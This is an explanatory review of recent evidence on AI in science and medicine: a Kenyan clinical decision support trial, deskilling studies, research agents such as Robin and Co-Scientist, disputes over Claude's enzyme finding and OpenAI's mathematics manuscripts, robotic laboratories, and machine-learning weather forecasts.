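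Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the AI tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent doctors then rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

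Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the doctors who rated the visits.

A stricter test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and experts judged which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. The rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, not a significant difference, according to ReachMD. Epocrates reports that reviewers who did not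 know which group they were assessing again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

Some of the errors AI prevented may have been unimportant, since most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does. But the trial was also too small to tell. Researchers would need more than 40,000 patients in each group to detect a 13% fall in treatment failures, which would match the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study. A two-week count also misses benefits that take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the condition, and the child may need surgery.

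Penda's biggest problems were getting advice to clinicians in time and getting them to act on it, rather than the model's medical knowledge. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Slow responses also delayed the advice, so Penda's engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Korom and colleagues preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason better, because late advice was useless. Clinicians acted on many more of the warnings only after managers coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues.

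How a tool presents its advice may matter as much as how capable it is. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 American doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. He suggests that a doctor can quickly check a mark on a mammogram but has to redo much of the reasoning to check a fluent diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the Kenyan results fit it reasonably well, because AI Consult flags a particular problem in the notes, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, and leaves the rest to the clinician.

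### Do doctors lose their skill?

Doctors who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which is known as deskilling. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, in which doctors looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspects that doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

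The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, and the fall is larger than chance would easily explain. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could have produced the same fall, and that nobody knows whether it lasted. The Decoder adds that the study involved only one AI system. Sánchez found no other direct study of deskilling, so the finding is best treated as a warning that still has to be tested in a proper trial.

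Even if the fall is real, patients may still be better off when doctors use the software. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. That gain is more than twice the Polish loss, although the trials had different patients. The loss would matter most when the software breaks down or a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

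Doctors can also make mistakes when using the software. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Even the very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than real software would, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a clinic. In a smaller study, ten British readers using AI caught fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when working alone.

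The Swedish trial was a poor test of whether using AI erodes radiologists' skills. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI, so they all kept practising without it. A hospital that used the software for every patient would lose that protection unless it set aside some sessions for reading without AI. It could then compare the results over several years. In Kenya, clinicians may instead have learned from an AI tool. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, though clinicians may only have learned to write notes that avoided warnings.

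### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He was partly right about the images, since by 2023 Lång and colleagues could cite studies of past mammograms in which software matched or beat breast radiologists. But he was wrong that training should stop, and he later conceded that he had been too broad and misjudged the timing.

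Ten years after Geoffrey Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists, breast screening has too few of them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a shortage of experienced readers that makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that the workload will grow because guidelines now recommend screening for more age groups. If a country had followed Hinton's advice, it would now have fewer people to read mammograms and reject the software's false alarms.

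Besides reading images, radiologists examine the women they recall, take tissue samples and discuss treatment with surgeons. Each extra cancer that AI helps to find adds to this work. An understaffed programme can use the hours saved on reading to catch up on these tasks long before it needs fewer radiologists.

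## General-purpose models as research assistants

Unlike Transpara, which does one part of a radiologist's job, research assistants built on general-purpose models attempt several parts of a scientist's job, including reading papers, suggesting explanations, proposing experiments and analysing results. *Nature* published papers on two of these assistants on 19 May 2026: Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse. People still did all the physical experiments.

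### How a research agent works

Robin combines several agents, each with its own job. Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how they work together once a scientist has typed in the name of a disease:

1. Robin writes general questions about the disease, and Crow answers them from published papers.
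2. Robin lists ten ways in which the disease might do its damage. For each, Crow describes a test on cells in a dish that could show whether a drug helps.
3. A language model compares the ten proposals two at a time, and Robin adopts the winner.
4. Robin suggests 30 drugs to try in that test. Falcon writes a report on the strengths and weaknesses of each, and another set of paired comparisons ranks them.
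5. People choose drugs from the top of the list, run the test and upload the data.
6. Finch writes and runs the analysis code. Robin uses the results to suggest follow-up experiments and a new list of drugs.

Co-Scientist also compares ideas in pairs, and it turns the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use. If ideas A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected chance that A wins is

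*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ) ÷ 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes to *R*ₐ + *K*(*S* − *P*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the change. An idea rated 200 points above its rival should win 76% of the time. If *K* is 32, a common value in chess, that idea gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss. Other agents in Co-Scientist check ideas against the literature, group similar ones and rewrite the highest-rated ones, which then compete again.

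Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that the ratings of Co-Scientist's ideas kept rising the longer it ran. But a language model judges the contests between ideas that set these ratings, so the rise shows only that a language model rates the later ideas higher. When human experts ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research problems, Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would average 2.5, so the experts preferred it only slightly.

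### Robin and a common cause of blindness

FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye engulf the waste shed by light-sensing cells. This process works less well in people with the disease.

Robin then reviewed about 400 papers to find drugs that might help the cells do this. Researchers tested its top five suggestions, and Robin followed up on one of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin next suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells. Finch's analysis showed that a gene called *ABCA1*, which helps cells pump out fats, had become three times as active. Ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, performed best in a second round of ten drugs. Japanese regulators have already approved it for glaucoma.

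Finch calculated that cells treated with ripasudil took in 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75 times. Analysts have to decide which readings come from single living cells and which from debris or clumps, and Finch's choices can vary between runs. Robin can therefore run Finch ten times and look for results that most runs share, but this doesn't help if most runs make the same mistake. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Finch still relies heavily on experts to write its instructions.

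The researchers also gave the cells fluorescent beads to engulf, because these were available, instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had recommended. A drug that helps cells take in beads for a few hours may have no effect on a patient's sight over several years.

Much of the idea had already been published. Other scientists had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. When the FutureHouse team checked why Robin had picked Y-27632, it found a paper showing that the chemical improved uptake in sluggish cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect this with a treatment for the dry form. Such connections can go unnoticed for years. Biologists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts by 2010, but took another ten years to find that it might also protect hearing.

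The *Nature* version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), adds a second candidate, KL001. According to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), KL001 acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to people. That paper also reports tests in cells taken directly from human eyes. Neither drug has yet been shown to help a patient with this disease, and any such treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026). *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can treat an idea as a discovery when it is only ready to be tested, and coverage of Robin could easily lead readers to do so.

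### Co-Scientist on leukaemia and bacteria

Google's team asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from its top 30. In a dish, three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells and two did almost nothing. One of the three, binimetinib, had already had limited success in a phase 2 trial in patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested trying it in newly diagnosed patients instead.

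The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that 10 nanomolar of KIRA6 halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell, while non-cancerous cells needed 180. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, and at those doses the drug would probably harm healthy cells before it stopped the cancer. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one type of leukaemia cell, the drugs reinforced each other in five of the combinations, and in another type they did so in three, but only two combinations worked consistently in both.

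In another project, Co-Scientist looked for ways to treat liver scarring. Two of the drugs tested as a result reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue without poisoning the cells, and one of them, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer drug.

Co-Scientist's most famous result is an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already worked out the answer but hadn't yet published it when they put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days, its top-ranked explanation matched theirs: the DNA travels in particles that pick up tails from different viruses. This is impressive, but the researchers had already chosen a good question and knew that it had an answer. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that they had also given the system their 2023 paper, which described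 these pieces of DNA taking viral tails.

These experiments show that the systems can suggest ideas worth testing, but they are weaker evidence that the suggestions are better than a specialist's. A laboratory could check this by comparing drugs chosen by the AI, by experts and at random, without telling the testers how each drug was chosen.

### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them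 down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of them. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Anthropic says its scientists gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work, while the agents decided which leads to follow. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) describes the follow-up. The team re-examined data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. It then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, that the enzyme uses these RNAs or that the system can edit genes. Dario Amodei called the finding preliminary.

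Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that he first came across them in 2022, and he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He used Claude throughout his research and gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, as well as an unpublished analysis of the same 2022 experiment. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, but accepts that "coincidences happen" and that he can't be sure.

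Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot see those conversations. It considers Claude's main contribution to be finding the link between the enzyme, the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Mestre says his group had found this link more than a year earlier.

Mestre has a strong case that he was first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that his group had discussed these systems with Mestre for years. *The New York Times* reviewed messages and figures that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in the research. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites an even earlier description of part of the system, a 2021 paper on one such enzyme and the non-coding DNA next to it.

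However, there is no public evidence that Mestre's data reached the model. A search of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins could have found the repeats without that data. An independent auditor with access to the training data and the agents' full records could probably settle the question. If the agents did find the system unaided, they did in a day what Anthropic says takes an expert weeks or months, although someone else had already found it.

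The dispute has already made some scientists wary. Shipman says that colleagues have asked whether AI companies train on their prompts, and Mestre is ending his projects with Claude. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's models to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. He raised a similar concern after OpenAI announced a solution to part of the problem. OpenAI denies having trained on his conversations. If researchers stop sharing unpublished work with these assistants, the assistants will be less useful to them, and a more capable model won't solve that.

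### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, nearly all the work of an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. They include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

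OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November, leaving the rest for human readers to check.

The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and affected two others that relied on it. The company also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae reports that outside experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals.

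Experts haven't had time to read all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish a low error rate. At two weeks each, one mathematician would need about 28 years to read them all. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show how often it succeeds.

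Opinions of the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI junk, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the solution to one of his favourite problems. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas was much more enthusiastic and said the release began a new era. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

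Existing models can already help researchers find published work. GPT-5, for example, found published solutions to ten problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that the model had solved these as open problems, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that such searches were AI's most immediate use in mathematics, because relevant papers are often scattered and use different terms for the same thing.

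### Why mathematics moves faster than biology

Each step in a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so Lean can check it mechanically, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to put it into checkable form and verify it. Fast checks also make proofs well suited to reinforcement learning.

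Mathematicians are still needed when Lean checks proofs. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to make sure that the statement means what it should. If someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept an easy proof that only showed there are infinitely many odd numbers. Lean also can't judge whether a theorem is new or interesting, or explain to a reader why it is true.

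Biology has no equivalent of Lean. To find out whether ripasudil helps cells clear waste, somebody has to grow the cells, add the drug and measure what happens. A positive result leads to a harder question, such as whether the drug works in an animal, and the last stage is a clinical trial. Each answer also comes with noise, so researchers have to repeat the experiment. For a laboratory that can only run a certain number of tests,

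confirmed findings per year = tests per year × share of tests that succeed

If a lab can test 100 drugs a year and 5% work, it gets five findings. An assistant that suggests 20,000 drugs instead of 200 doesn't change that number. The lab would get ten findings if the assistant ranked the drugs well enough to double the success rate, or if a robot doubled the number of tests.

AI tends to do better in biology when its results can be checked fairly quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins to stick to 15 targets, with little human help after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs stuck. The rate varied from 90% for the easiest target to zero for the hardest, so a laboratory still has to make and test the designs. It is also much simpler to determine whether a protein sticks to its target than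 whether it would make a good medicine.

### Judgement and hands-on skill

AI agents can do much of the work of a research project and still reach a conclusion that experts reject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

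Two papers are a small sample, and several stronger models have come out since July. But AI research should suit these agents unusually well, because they can run their own experiments on a computer. If they fall short there, slow laboratory work can't be the only obstacle. They may also be bad at deciding which experiments would answer a research question.

Hands-on work is another obstacle. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and newer models may be more helpful. Still, beginners learn much of laboratory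 technique by practice, and a chatbot can't detect most of the small mistakes that spoil an experiment.

### Laboratories run by robots

Robots could take over some of the handling, as they already do in many laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. Adaptyv Bio, which took part in Anthropic's protein tests, argues that AI biology needs automated laboratories as well as good models, so that a system can submit thousands of designs for testing and learn from the measurements.

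In 2020, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a wheeled robot with one arm to run experiments in an ordinary chemistry laboratory. The robot mixed ingredients, operated the instruments and measured how much hydrogen each mixture produced from water under light. A search program used the results to choose the next mixtures. In eight days, the robot ran 688 experiments and found a mixture six times as active as the one it had started with. The system didn't use a language model, so laboratories can build more like it regardless of progress in frontier AI.

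The Liverpool robot's results were easy to read because an instrument measured the amount of hydrogen. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had to identify what it had made. Software chose recipes for compounds not known to have been made before, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

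A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reviewed the data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns and had ignored disorder. Many target compounds were supposed to have two metals in separate, regular positions, but chemists already knew of compounds with the same ingredients in which the metals are mixed at random. The critics thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably these known compounds.

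Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray diffraction patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots mixed, heated and measured the samples with little help, but specialists in crystal structures still had to go through the patterns one by one to work out what the samples contained.

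## Weather forecasts from machine learning

Forecasters can check a prediction of tomorrow's temperature against thermometer readings within a day, whereas chemists argued for months about what A-Lab had made. Narrow weather models also had ready users, because nearly every country already has an agency that issues forecasts. The first machine-learning models to rival the best conventional forecasts appeared in 2022, and by early 2025 a major forecasting centre was running one every day.

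### Solving equations on a grid

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Software combines readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with the previous forecast, which fills the gaps between instruments. This gives a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for every point on a three-dimensional grid. A supercomputer applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to work out conditions a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

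The leading conventional model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of AI models on the South Asian monsoon, ECMWF's main forecast has grid points 9 km apart. Clouds can be much smaller than that, so the model estimates their effects with simplified formulas. A finer grid would help, but halving the spacing takes about eight times as much computing, because it gives four times as many columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long.

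### Learning from past weather

A learned model doesn't solve these equations. It trains on past weather, usually from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere over recent decades. The network takes the last one or two states of the atmosphere and predicts the next:

state in 6 hours = *F*(state now, state 6 hours ago)

Training adjusts the weights in *F* until its predictions come close to ERA5. To forecast further ahead, the software uses each prediction as the input for the next, repeating this forty times to make a ten-day forecast.

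Google DeepMind's GraphCast made machine-learning weather forecasting famous. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the best conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Newer models have since outperformed GraphCast.

Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that forecasts from early machine-learning models tended to be too smooth and lacked small-scale features. This follows from training a network to minimise the squared error. Suppose a cold front has an even chance of arriving tomorrow, so the afternoon will be either 20°C or 30°C. A forecast of 25°C has a squared error of 25 either way, while a forecast of 20°C has a squared error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. Training therefore pushes the network towards 25°C, even though that temperature won't occur.

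### Why forecasters run many forecasts

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting conditions can lead to quite different weather a week or two later. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 15 out of 50 forecasts show rain, the chance of rain is about 30%. An ensemble can also show a small chance of a disaster, which averaging the forecasts would hide.

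GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, uses diffusion to make ensembles. It starts with random noise covering the globe and uses the last two states of the atmosphere to turn that noise into a plausible state for 12 hours later. It then uses the new state to produce the next one, and 30 of these steps give a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast. In the cold-front example, about half of the forecasts would show 20°C and half 30°C. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that the model took eight minutes to make a forecast and beat ECMWF's conventional ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures.

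Its successor, WeatherNext 2, doesn't need the repeated removal of noise. Its developers trained it to produce good ensembles directly, using a score that Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also use to judge forecasts:

score = average of |*x*ⱼ − *y*| − ½ × average of |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|

Here *y* is what happened, and *x*ⱼ and *x*ₖ are forecasts picked at random from the ensemble. Lower scores are better. The first part raises the score when forecasts are far from the truth, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts differ from one another. In the cold-front example, a large ensemble in which every forecast is 25°C scores 5. One split evenly between 20°C and 30°C scores 5 − ½ × 5 = 2.5.

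### What a forecast costs

ECMWF (2025) says that its learned model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than conventional methods. According to TechSpot, the learned model at NOAA, the American weather agency, makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the agency's conventional model uses. NOAA's learned ensemble uses 9% of the computing of the conventional one, Unofficial Networks (2025) reports. These figures leave out the energy used in training and the conventional systems that still supply the starting conditions.

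Machine-learning forecasts take little computation, which makes larger ensembles possible. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says that the company ran 50 forecasts at a time for each cyclone in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Larger ensembles matter most for rare events. If a storm has a 1 in 200 chance of suddenly strengthening, an ensemble of 50 has a 78% chance of containing no such case (0.995⁵⁰), even if the model is perfect. An ensemble of 1,000 would contain about five.

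### From papers to public forecasts

On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its conventional model. It sent AIFS forecasts to 46 sites around the world on the first full day, and also publishes them for free. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beats the conventional model on the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 forecasts in July 2025. Its researchers have since extended AIFS to the ocean surface, and *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports wave height errors about 10% lower than the conventional wave model's.

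NOAA followed in December 2025 with three systems. The first makes single forecasts, and Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model, as they describe in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. The second, a learned ensemble, stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the conventional ensemble. The third combines the two ensembles and consistently beat both in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Learned and conventional models probably make somewhat different mistakes, so agencies have a reason to keep both.

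### Two hurricane seasons

The National Hurricane Center, which is part of NOAA, first used AI models in its forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare where each forecast put a storm with where the storm actually went. Converted to kilometres, the average errors were:

| Track error in 2025 (km) | Atlantic, 2 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 2 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
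|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 77 | 321 | 72 | 162 |
| Official forecast | 91 | 312 | 76 | 207 |
| European conventional model | 121 | 323 | 100 | 252 |
| American conventional model | 146 | 671 | 101 | 295 |

The table overstates DeepMind's advantage over the conventional models a little, because DeepMind's figure is for the average of an ensemble, in which some errors cancel out, while the conventional models made single forecasts. The average of the American conventional ensemble was 356 km off in the Atlantic at five days, compared with 671 km for the single forecast. But it was still 127 km off at two days, compared with 77 km for DeepMind. The five-day figures for the Atlantic come from only 59 forecasts, often several for the same storm. The human forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions, so the official forecast is not independent of them.

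The model had less of an advantage on wind speed. In the Atlantic, its average error at two days was 23 km/h, compared with 24 for the official forecast, but at five days its error was 41, compared with 38. Even so, its greatest success was with Hurricane Melissa, a storm that strengthened very fast. The model gave forecasters the confidence to predict, about three days ahead, that Melissa would hit Jamaica as an extremely powerful storm. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, says that the Center had never before predicted the top category for a storm that was still in the lowest. Both the Center and Google warned against judging the model on one storm.

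The model forecast storm tracks even better in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than those of the official forecast, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and a weighted blend of several models beat both. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first showed it heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's showed it heading for the western Florida Panhandle. The Center followed DeepMind's forecast, and KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that the storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026), so the evidence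 on the model's 2026 performance comes mostly from the Pacific.

People deciding whether to evacuate a town need forecasts that are consistent as well as accurate. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were the lowest of any forecast, but its predictions shifted from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. For Isaias, the AI models were more consistent, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, says in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Forecasters still have to decide which models suit a particular storm, and the error figures don't show how many lives better track forecasts have saved.

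### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The clearest attempt to use machine-learning forecasts to help poor people took place in India, where more than 100 million farmers depend on the summer monsoon. If farmers sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die, but if they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season.

In 2025, the Indian government texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The University of Chicago, which helped choose the models, says the best results came from blending AIFS, historical data and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts. The forecasts also predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that designed the messages and tested them with farmers, calls the programme the world's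 largest targeted use of AI weather forecasts for farmers.

The Indian government reports that in telephone surveys in two of the states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, mainly about when to prepare the land and sow. The surveys relied on farmers' own accounts and had no comparison group, so they can't show whether anyone earned more.

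*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from an earlier randomised trial of monsoon forecasts, which were not made by AI, in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less on some supplies, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier spent more. The trial shows that farmers will act on a forecast they trust. It is weaker evidence about income, because it covered only one monsoon and the value of a forecast varies with the weather.

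Forecasts like these could spread without better AI. *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025) reports that the Chicago group is testing existing models in East and West Africa and that 30 countries should eventually benefit. Each country needs local rainfall records for testing the models and a way to reach farmers in their own language.

### Records, fine detail and dependence on older models

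A model that learns from past weather might fail in weather unlike any it was trained on. Van Velthoven and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that seemed to confirm this. GraphCast and two similar models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much, and they did worse than ECMWF's conventional forecast. Their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

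But those models predict averages, which are bound to understate extremes. Suppose the record is 40°C and the forecast is centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The single best guess is below the record, but the chance of breaking it is about 9%. Researchers have to use ensembles to test whether learned models can predict such a chance.

Two studies from October 2026 tested ensemble forecasts of record-breaking weather in 2022. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's conventional ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Agencies normally correct conventional forecasts for known errors before publishing them, and doing so reduced the conventional ensemble's misses to 9% to 16%. However, the corrected forecasts predicted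 too many records, and WeatherNext 2 still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar advantage for learned ensembles on heat and cold, but the advantage on wind weakened for the most extreme records and for forecasts further ahead. The fear that learned models miss records looks overstated for heat but is harder to dismiss for wind, though both studies cover only one year.

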